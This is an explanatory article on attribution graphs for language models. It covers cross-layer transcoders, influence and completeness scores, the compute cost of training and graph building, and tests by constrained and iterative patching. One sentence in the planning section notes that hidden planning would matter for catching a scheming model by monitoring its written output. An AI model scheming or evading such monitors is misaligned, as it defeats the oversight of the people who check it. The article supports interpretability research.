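# Testing attribution graphs by perturbation, and what the tests cost compared with building the graphs

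## What is an attribution graph, and why does it need testing?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, concepts active inside the model and candidate next words, and its arrows show how strongly each node raised or lowered the others. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks do by working out the steps of their internal computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the core of the method on small open models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic then extended it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which gave attribution graphs the form that later work mostly follows.

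One of the Anthropic examples starts from the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The graph for that completion has three main paths, which run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to internal units with labels such as "say D", and from there to "say DAG" and the output. The graph may explain the completion, but it may not match the 18-layer model, because Ameisen and colleagues drew it from a second, more readable network that they trained to imitate part of the first. Testing the match is a separate job from building the graph, with separate costs. Someone has to suppress "Digital", for example, in the original model and check whether everything downstream changes as the graph predicts.

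### The model underneath

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer of the model computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector (its embedding) and everything the layers so far have added.

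Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights over the tokens so far, then copies information from them through a fixed linear map, in proportion to those weights. The MLP works on one position at a time and passes the vector there through many neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to its input. A normalization step rescales the residual stream before each part uses it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

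If the whole model were linear, any output would be a sum of contributions, and simple algebra could trace it back to its sources. Attention patterns, normalization and above all the MLP neurons prevent this because they are nonlinear. A single neuron also tends to respond to many unrelated things, so even a perfect wiring diagram of neurons would be hard to read.

### Features and the cross-layer transcoder

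A transcoder is an auxiliary network that replaces an MLP's neurons with units that are easier to interpret. It learns to produce the same output as the MLP from the same input, using many more units, of which only a few are active at a time. These units are called features, and they often match a concept that a person can name. One feature that Dunefsky and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, an early open model, responds most to fragments like "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", which mostly belong to Polish surnames. They also examined 50 random transcoder features from another small model, Pythia-410M, mixed with 50 from a rival method, without knowing which method each came from. They saw a recognizable pattern in 41 of the 50 transcoder features.

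A feature in an ordinary transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that same layer. In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues, it reads at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Let x(ℓ) be the residual stream that the MLP in layer ℓ receives, and y(ℓ) the output of that MLP. The encoder computes the activations of the layer's features:

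a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

Each row of the matrix E(ℓ) is the encoder vector of one feature, the direction in the residual stream to which it responds. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest as they are, which keeps most features silent on most inputs. The decoders then assemble an estimate of the MLP output from the features of this layer and of every earlier one:

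ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

A feature in layer 3 of a 12-layer model would thus have ten decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 12. Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to minimize the squared distance between ŷ(ℓ) and y(ℓ), summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity that pushes the network to use few features at a time. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, has 30 million, of which 235 are active. Training a CLT takes a lot of compute, but it is done once and the same CLT is used for every later graph.

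### From replacement model to local replacement model

The replacement model is the underlying model (the original language model) with the estimates ŷ(ℓ) substituted for its MLP outputs and its attention left unchanged. It runs on any text, but it is a mediocre copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on tokens that the underlying model predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same top token as the underlying model half the time. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, and they compound.

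For a single prompt there is a way round this. Run the underlying model on the prompt once and record what happens inside. Then build a local replacement model, which takes its attention patterns and normalization denominators from the record instead of computing them afresh. At every layer and token it also adds a constant to the transcoder's estimate, equal to the transcoder's error on this prompt:

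e(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)

On this prompt, the local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the underlying model. The first MLP's substitute receives the same input as the MLP itself. The transcoder returns ŷ(1), and the constant adds the difference y(1) − ŷ(1), so the next layer also receives the correct input. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

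However, the match is not evidence about mechanism, because it would hold no matter how bad the transcoder was. If a transcoder returned only zeros, its errors would be the entire MLP outputs, and adding them back as constants would still produce a match.

Suppose, for example, that an MLP squares its input, while the transcoder has learned to multiply by 1.5. At an input of 2, the MLP gives 4 and the transcoder gives 3, so the error constant is 1 and the corrected substitute also gives 4. If the input rises to 3, the MLP gives 9, but the substitute gives 4.5 plus the same constant, or 5.5. Ameisen and colleagues liken the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the original model and the replacement model respond to the same perturbation.

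### Nodes and edges

Once attention and normalization are fixed, the only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is the threshold inside each feature. Everything between one feature and the next is linear, and the attribution graph sets out those linear connections for one prompt. It has four types of node:

- Token nodes are the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt.
- Feature nodes are the active features at each position. A feature that is active on two tokens appears twice.
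- Error nodes hold the constants e(ℓ), one for each layer and token. They have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, since the transcoder offers no account of where the error came from.
- Output nodes are the likeliest next tokens, as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the linear path between the two. To find w(s→t), take the vector that s writes at each layer before t's own. Carry it along every route to t's layer and position, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, and measure how far the result points along t's encoder vector. In symbols, w(s→t) is the sum of D(s,ℓ)ᵀ J E(t) over the layers ℓ from that of s up to the one just before t. Here D(s,ℓ) is the decoder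 vector of s for layer ℓ, E(t) is the encoder vector of t, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change at one place in the residual stream carries over to another when every nonlinear part stays fixed. Edges from tokens and errors follow the same recipe without the factor a(s).

If s has an activation of 2 and the path has a strength of 1.5, the edge has a weight of 3. The total input to t, before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edge weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls these direct effects exact, provided that attention patterns and normalization are held fixed. The graph for "DAG" shows that information about "Digital" reached the end of the prompt, but because attention patterns are held fixed, it doesn't show why any attention head moved the information there.

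### Influence and a toy graph

With around a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. To find the nodes that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Let A be the matrix of these normalized edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A path from one node to another has a strength equal to the product of its edges. The matrix A² then holds the summed strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and the total over all lengths is the influence matrix:

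B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, and the series ends because edges only run forwards. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output node's row. If there are several output nodes, it is the average of the node's entries in their rows, weighted by the output nodes' probabilities. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that strongly suppresses the output scores as high as one that strongly promotes it.

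A toy graph makes this concrete. It has one token, two features, two error nodes and a single output. The token feeds feature A. Feature B receives an edge of 3 from feature A and an edge of 1 from an error node, which makes 75% and 25% after scaling. The output gets 80% of its input from feature B and 20% from the other error node. (The letters of the features have nothing to do with those of the matrices.)

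| Node | Scaled inputs | Influence on the output | Share of input not from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 80% feature B, 20% error | 1 (set by convention) | 0.80 |
| Feature B | 75% feature A, 25% error | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Feature A | 100% token | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Token | none | 0.60 | no inputs |
| Error node into feature B | none | 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 | no inputs |
| Error node into the output | none | 0.20 | no inputs |

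### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and travels only through features. It equals the probability that a random walk backwards from the output ends at a token rather than an error node. At each node, the walk picks one input with probability equal to that input's scaled weight, and it stops when it reaches a node with no inputs. In the toy graph, the score is 0.80 × 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.60.

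The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. For the toy graph, the score is (1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 1.00) / (1 + 0.80 + 0.60) = 2.00 / 2.40, or about 0.83.

The figure of 0.83 depends on how we treat nodes without inputs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which takes both scores from Ameisen and colleagues, defines completeness by the fraction of each node's input edges that come from features or tokens. Tokens and error nodes have no input edges, so on a literal reading they have no such fraction and drop out of the average. A program that counted them as fully explained would give 0.88 for the same graph. The output's weight of 1 also depends on a convention, because no path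 leads from the output to itself and its entry in the influence matrix is zero. In their code for removing edges, Ameisen and colleagues replace this zero with the output's probability, which is 1 for a single certain output. The value of 0.83 is therefore consistent with the published wording and code, though the definition doesn't rule out 0.88.

The toy values are close to real ones. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a graph of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Others use the same two names for somewhat different quantities. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the versions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and graphs. Only grouped features count towards the explained share there, so a graph with many ungrouped features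 can score much lower.

### Pruning

A graph with a million edges is too large to read, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together hold about 80% of the total. They then score each edge by multiplying its scaled weight by the influence of its target (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 for the edge between the toy graph's two features), and keep the top edges that together hold about 98% of the total score. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in five hundred. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of thresholds is subjective. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) starts from the 4,096 most influential features and keeps 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

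Anything pruned from the graph counts as unexplained. In one acronym graph, lowering the node threshold from 0.95 to the default of 0.80 cut the number of nodes from 236 to 55 and the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. Pruning can affect the replacement and completeness scores very differently. In the toy graph, pruning feature A leaves no path from the token, so the replacement score falls to zero. The completeness score falls only to 0.44, because the output still gets most of its input from feature B, even though nothing in the graph now explains feature B.

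### Why the graph needs testing

Neither score measures mechanistic faithfulness. If a better transcoder eliminated both error nodes in the toy graph, both scores would rise to 1, but the path from the token through the two features to the output would still run through the transcoder rather than the model's own MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the one the MLPs compute, and would then go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

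Because its features can write to many layers, a CLT can easily produce the right values through different steps than the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the answer is "Denmark". A graph made with ordinary single-layer transcoders contains a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT collapses the whole chain into layer 1 features that write directly to all the layers above, which makes the graph much shorter. But if the underlying model does build up the signal step by step, interrupting it halfway would have effects that no arrow in the CLT's graph represents.

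People use these arrows to draw conclusions about important questions, such as whether a model plans ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, the words "Someone who handles financial records is", and it continued with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant", which the model has not yet written, feed features that promote "an". This suggests that the model plans ahead without putting the plan into words, which would matter to anyone who hopes to catch a scheming model by monitoring what it writes. Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence before calling this planning, because information can be present in a model's internals without the model using it.

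In the toy graph, switching off feature A reduces the input to feature B from 4 to 1. If feature B's threshold is above 1, feature B becomes inactive and the output loses 80% of its input. If the threshold is below 1, feature B keeps a quarter of its activation and the output loses 60%. These predictions follow from the graph and the transcoder's weights, but the underlying model has MLP neurons instead of feature B. The change gives those neurons a different input vector, and components that were inactive on the original prompt may become active and make up for part of the loss. The predictions can therefore be tested only by making the change in the underlying model and running it.

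## What does it cost to build an attribution graph?

Building attribution graphs for a model first requires training a transcoder. This takes hundreds or thousands of hours on a data-centre GPU, but it only has to be done once, because every graph of that model can use the same transcoder. Computing the graph for one prompt then takes seconds or minutes. Someone also has to read each graph, label its features and group them, which takes an hour or more by hand.

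### Training the transcoder

To give other groups a rough sense of the expense, Ameisen and colleagues estimated what it would take to train CLTs for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Compute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | about 210 H100-hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | about 3,844 H100-hours |

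A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and an H100-hour is one hour on an Nvidia H100, a GPU common in AI data centres. The times assume the chip runs at half its peak speed.

The larger model has about 3.5 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but its CLT costs 18 times as much, partly because CLT features need more decoder vectors in a deeper model. A feature in an ordinary (per-layer) transcoder has one decoder vector, whereas a CLT feature in layer ℓ of an L-layer model has L − ℓ + 1. If every layer has the same number of features, the average is (L + 1)/2 vectors per feature, or roughly half the model's depth. A model with twice as many layers and the same number of features per layer therefore needs about four times as many decoder vectors, because it has twice as many features and each needs about twice as many vectors.

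Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and its residual stream holds 2,304 numbers per token. An average feature therefore has 13.5 decoder vectors and one encoder vector, and 2 million features have about 67 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training on a billion tokens takes 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, close to the published estimate. The same calculation explains the increase in compute for the 9B model. Its CLT has 2.5 times the features and trains on three times the tokens, its vectors are about 1.55 times as long, and each feature has about 1.55 times as many vectors. Together, these factors multiply the compute by about 18.

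Training a CLT for a frontier model would take far more compute. Ameisen and colleagues trained their 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's dimensions, but if they matched those of Gemma 2 9B, the run would have needed about 32 times the compute in the table's second row, or more than 120,000 H100-hours.

A measured run on a small model suggests that the table may be optimistic. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library for training CLTs and a trial of it on Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta. The CLT had about a million features, and training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. By the six-operations rule, it should have taken about 20 H100-hours at half the chips' peak speed. Network traffic may account for some of the gap. A CLT of this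 size doesn't fit on one GPU, so each GPU holds some of the features, and the GPUs have to add up their partial predictions at every training step. In Anthropic's set-up, this multiplies the bandwidth that per-layer transcoders need by the number of layers. For a group without Anthropic's infrastructure, 210 hours is probably the low end.

Draye and colleagues had already cut some unnecessary computation. An inactive feature's decoder vectors add nothing to the estimate, so once few enough features are active, their software looks up only the vectors of the active ones. Ameisen and colleagues had not tried this, but thought it could in principle save a factor of up to half the number of layers. Training also requires a lot of storage, because it uses the recorded inputs and outputs of every MLP for hundreds of millions of tokens. For the Llama run, rounding and compression reduced this data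 from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

Finding settings that work also takes GPU time, on top of the final training run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) breaks down this time for per-layer transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, a later Google model. Training five sets covering all the model's layers took about 140 hours on an H200, a GPU similar to the H100 but with more memory. Runs and sweeps over settings on a single layer took about 300 hours.

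Most researchers can avoid all of this by downloading a transcoder. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free library for computing graphs on open models. The library, described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), also displays graphs and runs perturbations, but it leaves training to other software, partly because training is so expensive. It comes with CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and a 1B Llama model, and with per-layer transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models up to 14B. A later list, which a fork of the project published on the *circuit-tracer* page of PyPI (Python's public package index), adds a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models up to 27B.

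### Computing the graph for one prompt

With a transcoder in hand, the remaining computation is to find the edges. The strength of the path from a source s to a target t is the sum of D(s,ℓ)ᵀ J E(t) over layers, and the useful thing about this expression is that J E(t) doesn't depend on the source. The program can compute it once for each target and reuse it for every source:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and set up the local replacement model.
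2. Pick a target feature, place its encoder vector E(t) at the layer and position where the feature reads, and run a backward pass. This is the procedure that computes gradients during training, here with every nonlinear part frozen. It carries the vector back through the residual stream and the attention heads. At each earlier layer and position it leaves a vector that shows how a small change there would alter the target's input.
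3. For each source, take the dot product of that vector with what the source writes there, add up the results over the layers it writes to, and multiply by the source's activation. This gives every edge into the target.
4. Repeat for every other active feature and for each output node.

Building a graph therefore takes about one backward pass per active feature. With 88 active features per token, as in the largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer model, a prompt of 20 tokens has 1,760 feature nodes and needs about that many passes. Going through the pairs of features one at a time would take up to 1.5 million calculations. The passes are independent, so a GPU can run many at once (256 by default, according to PyPI).

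Doubling the length of a prompt at least quadruples the work, because there are about twice as many active features, and so twice as many passes, and each pass has to cover twice the text. The table of edges also grows fourfold. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with 100 active features per token would have 100,000 feature nodes and a table of 10 billion entries, which takes up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

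Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by building the graph adaptively. The program starts at the output nodes and computes their incoming edges. It then estimates which of the features found so far have the most influence on the output, runs backward passes from those, updates the estimates and repeats until it has explored a set number of nodes. In the toy graph of the previous section, the output's backward pass would find feature B, and the pass from feature B would find feature A. If the program stopped there, feature A would have no incoming edges, and the influence calculation would treat it as an error node. The method underestimates the importance of features that act through many unexplored nodes.

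In their study of planning, Hanna and Ameisen limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. At 88 features per token, that would include every feature for a prompt of about 85 tokens. Each graph took a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14B model. They used per-layer transcoders, which take less compute to train and need less memory than cross-layer transcoders. All their experiments, including graphs for hundreds of prompts in each of five models, take about one day on a single H200.

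Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because the transcoders are often much larger than the model. Hanna and colleagues keep the decoders on disk and load them onto the GPU only when needed. This lets Gemma 2 2B run with 15 gigabytes of GPU memory, which Google's free Colab service provides, while larger models need up to 40. The disk still has to hold everything, and Hanna and Ameisen recommend 3 terabytes for replicating their work.

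### Reading, labelling and grouping

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, estimates that understanding a circuit takes a person "a few hours", even for prompts of only tens of words. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, report that a full annotation takes one to two researcher-hours, a figure they credit to Anthropic's companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. The two estimates are compatible because understanding a circuit takes more than labelling and grouping its features.

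Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To label a feature, a researcher looks at the passages of text on which it is most active, the tokens it promotes and its neighbours in the graph. Features that respond to a particular word or promote one are easy to label. The more abstract ones in the middle layers take more work, and mistakes are common. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they first thought one feature represented "the sum ends in 5", based on the text that followed it. They saw that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 only after they plotted its activity over all two-digit sums.

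The next step is to group related features into supernodes. In the "DAG" graph, three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so it makes sense to treat them as one supernode. In a sentence about digital cameras, the initial would be irrelevant, and the same features might belong with others about electronics. The right grouping depends on the prompt and on the claim the researcher wants to make. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed, so they made the groups by hand.

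They also found that a larger CLT tends to split a concept into more specific features, which makes grouping more necessary. In one check, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all twelve. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, so a group that works for one prompt can't simply be reused for the next.

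Automatic grouping has improved since then. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes fixed rules that name each feature after the word on which its activation peaks across a set of related test prompts, then merge features with the same name and role. Patel and colleagues instead use a language model, GPT-5 mini. It describes each feature from examples, sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features, and about $0.60 for a graph of around 585.

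To compare the automatic groups with human ones, they used 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had already annotated. A language model was given a description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and asked to pick the one feature that belonged to the supernode. It was right 67% of the time with the human groups and 81% with the automatic groups closest to them in size, compared with 10% for guessing. This is good evidence that the labels fit the features, but the labels can still leave out what the features do in the computation. On arithmetic prompts, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. The method also ignores each feature's layer and position and all the edges between features, which human readers use.

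Automated annotation clearly helps in choosing which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia, had another language model rate how interesting they were, and read the ten highest-rated, two of which seemed worth reporting. At $0.05 per graph, the annotation would have cost about $50, whereas annotating 1,000 graphs by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

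### Fixed and per-prompt costs

If T is the cost of training the transcoder, n the number of prompts that researchers study with it, c the cost of computing one graph and h the cost of reading it, then

average cost per graph = T/n + c + h

Only the training term shrinks as n grows. For the two Gemma 2 estimates, it falls as follows:

| Graphs made with one CLT | Training share per graph, 2B | Training share per graph, 9B |
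|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 H100-hours | 3,844 H100-hours |
| 100 | 2.1 hours | 38 hours |
| 1,000 | 13 minutes | 3.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.3 minutes | 23 minutes |

At 200 graphs, each graph's share of the training for the 2B model is already down to about an hour of GPU time, while reading a graph by hand still takes an hour or two of a researcher's time, which is much more expensive. But for someone who wants to understand a single output of a new model, training is nearly the whole cost. Perturbation tests add a cost for each graph, and that cost doesn't fall as n grows, unlike the share of training.

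Building one graph takes little compute, but the total can become substantial over many graphs. The 2026 work on Gemma 3 4B used about 65 H200-hours for circuit attribution, nearly half as many as it used to train its five full sets of transcoders.

Some of the reading can be done once instead of for every graph. The text examples that most activate a feature don't depend on the prompt, so Hanna and colleagues ask anyone who adds a new transcoder to compute them once for every feature. Neuronpedia also stores machine-written feature descriptions that people can reuse for any later graph. The grouping still has to be done for each prompt, for the reasons above.

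A new model requires training new transcoders, but a new version of an existing model may not always require it. One of the demonstrations on PyPI applies transcoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B to the version that Google later tuned to follow instructions. The more such tuning has changed the MLPs, the larger the errors in the resulting graphs are likely to be.

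## How is a graph tested by suppressing and steering features?

Features exist only in the transcoder, so researchers can't switch one off directly in the underlying model. But they can use a feature's decoder vectors to work out what it contributes to the MLP outputs, according to the transcoder. They subtract this contribution from the real MLP outputs, run the rest of the model, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Adding more of the contribution amplifies the feature. The steering factor, m, multiplies the feature's activation. A factor of 0 removes the feature, −1 reverses it and 2 doubles it.

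### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose one or more features (usually a supernode), a steering factor and a range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, calculate an altered MLP output from the recorded one.
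4. Run the model with these altered outputs in place of the MLPs in the range, and with the recorded attention patterns throughout.
5. After the last layer in the range, let the MLPs compute their own outputs again from whatever now reaches them.
6. Read the activations of the other features and the output logits, and compare them with the original run.

For a single feature s, the altered output in step 3 is

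y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (m − 1) × a(s) × D(s,ℓ)

Here y(ℓ) is the recorded output of the MLP in layer ℓ, a(s) is the feature's recorded activation and D(s,ℓ) is its decoder vector for that layer. If the researcher steers several features, their terms add up. Suppose the MLP output is 10 in some direction and the feature accounts for 3 of it. Removing the feature leaves 7, and reversing its sign leaves 4. Whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct is part of y(ℓ), so it stays in the model.

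The method is "constrained" because the MLPs inside the range can't react to the change. The test also holds the attention patterns fixed, because the graph's edges treat them as fixed, so it can't show how the model's attention would shift if the features really changed.

The range has to cover several layers because a CLT feature writes to several layers. An edge in the graph sums everything the source writes before the target's layer, so changing one layer would test only part of the edge. But a range that ran to the last layer would fix every MLP output and leave nothing in the model to respond. The best last layer for the range depends on the graph. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features affect the output mostly through the groups "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues expect the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13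 and then shrink as the end of the range moves to later layers, because a range that includes these groups' layers also fixes the MLP outputs through which the groups would have acted. For the main acronym tests, they chose the range with the largest effect.

### Why not subtract the feature at every layer?

Subtracting the feature's decoder vector at each layer while the model runs as usual can count the same effect more than once.

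Suppose that a model's first MLP writes a 1 to the residual stream, and that each of the next two MLPs writes a copy of the total so far. Layer 2 then writes 1 and layer 3 writes 2, which makes 4 altogether. A CLT could represent all this as one feature in layer 1, with decoder values of 1, 1 and 2 for the three layers. Removing the feature should leave nothing:

| | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | Layer 3 writes | Total |
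|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Subtracting the decoder value at every layer | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Constrained patching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, layer 2 has nothing to copy, so it would write 0 anyway, but the researcher still subtracts 1. Layer 3 copies the resulting −1, and the researcher then subtracts 2 more. The intervention was meant to lower the total by 4 but lowers it by 8.

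In this example, subtracting only at layer 1 would also have given the right answer. If layers 2 and 3 had instead computed their values directly from the token, without using what layer 1 wrote, subtracting only at layer 1 would have left 3 of the 4, and subtracting at every layer would have been correct. The CLT feature could look the same in both cases. Constrained patching gives 0 either way, because it sets the MLP outputs to precalculated values instead of adding to whatever the model computes.

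The drawback of fixing the MLP outputs is that it removes some real effects of steering. If a researcher steers a layer 1 feature over layers 1 to 5, a feature in layer 3 may change, but the fixed MLP outputs overwrite at least some of what that change would have caused in layers 4 and 5. The lost effects are knock-on effects, which reach their target through at least one other feature.

### Iterative patching

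Iterative patching includes the knock-on effects within the range. After each change, the program uses the transcoder to recompute the features that read from the altered layers, decodes them again, and continues to the end of the range. It then puts the resulting residual stream back into the underlying model. Features that were inactive on the original prompt can become active during this recomputation.

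Here the transcoder replaces the model's own MLPs, but the test was meant to check whether the two behave alike. Errors can also grow from layer to layer, because each layer passes its errors to the next. In the earlier example of an MLP that squares its input, raising the input from 2 to 3 gave 9 in the model and 5.5 in the substitute. If a second MLP squares the result again, the model's answer is 81. A second substitute that also multiplies by 1.5, corrected to match the model on the original input, gives 18.25.

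Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider iterative patching less suitable for checking the edges of a graph. Yet it is the default in Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* library, which offers constrained patching as an option, so two groups that report "steering a feature" may have run different tests. To steer a feature with the library, a user specifies its layer, position and index, and the new activation value. One demonstration sets feature 3829 in layer 8, at position 3 of a prompt about Michael Jordan, to 5.0. Because the user has to supply the activation itself, they must look up a feature's original value before reversing it. The library returns the new logits and the new activations of all the other features, and it can also steer a model during the generation of longer text.

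### The acronym test

For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model gives "DAG" a probability of 99.2%. Ameisen and colleagues reversed one supernode at a time and recorded each other supernode's total activation as a fraction of its original value. Reversing the features for "Digital", "Analytics" or "Group" lowered the activation of the features for saying that word's initial. The activation of the "say DA_" supernode fell when they reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected of features that promote both letters.

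Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the output. Changing the steering factor for "say _A" from −1 to −5 did produce an effect. The paper gives two reasons why −1 was too weak. The "say _A" supernode contains only one feature, whereas "say D_" contains six. Also, "say _A" influences the output indirectly, through "say DA_".

The published graph makes it possible to check this explanation. It lists the inputs of one of the "say DA_" features as shares of its total input, counting negative inputs as positive. Adding up the shares by supernode gives:

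| Source supernode | Features listed as inputs | Share of input | Change in input at m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Analytics" | 4 | 25% | −50% |
| "Digital" | 3 | 16% | −32% |
| "say D_" | 3 | 11% | −21% |
| "say _A" | 1 | 4% | −8% |

The last column is the share multiplied by (m − 1), so reversing a feature (m = −1) takes away twice what it contributed. Multiplying "say _A" by −5 takes away six times its contribution, or about 23%, which is about as much as reversing "say D_" takes away. The graph therefore predicts the weak result at −1. The contribution of "say _A" on the original prompt is small, and the result at −5 shows only that the feature can affect the output when it is changed this much.

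### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". In the graph, some features respond to the last digits of the two numbers and others to their approximate size. The last-digit features feed a "lookup" feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature promotes sums ending in 5. Separate paths, which include features for values around 92, estimate the size of the sum. The paths combine to give 95.

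The lookup step is necessary because a feature can only add up its inputs and apply a threshold. Suppose a feature were active on 1+4 and 2+3 but on no sum other than 5. Its total input across 1+4 and 2+3 would equal its total input across 1+3 and 2+4, since both pairs of sums use the same four numbers. If its input is above the threshold for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be above the threshold for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, which add up to 4 and 6. So the model can't go from the separate numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step.

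Ameisen and colleagues again reversed one supernode at a time. When they reversed the last-digit features of either number, the lookup features and the later features for sums ending in 5 or 95 became much weaker, while the features for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. Both results fit the graph, which shows two separate paths.

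The model's answers are harder to interpret, because an explanation that fits one of them fails for another. With the "ends in 6" features reversed, the model confidently answered 98. It may have added 9 to itself once the 6 was gone, giving a last digit of 8, while the size path still put the answer in the nineties. By the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that "such numerology must be taken with a grain of salt".

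The first explanation is weak because nothing in the graph predicted an 8. The graph predicted that the answer's last digit would no longer reliably be 5 and that its approximate size would stay the same, and 91 fits that as well as 98 does. It is easy to explain a changed digit afterward. If the model had answered 99, someone could have said that it treated the missing 6 as a zero. Such an explanation is evidence only if it also correctly predicts the result of the next experiment, which the first explanation did not.

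Steering the later features gave less exact but perhaps more useful results. Reversing the lookup features spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, and reversing the "sum ends in 95" features spread them over a wider range. This is roughly what should happen if the model loses its precise information and must rely on the size estimate.

### Which parts of the test can fail?

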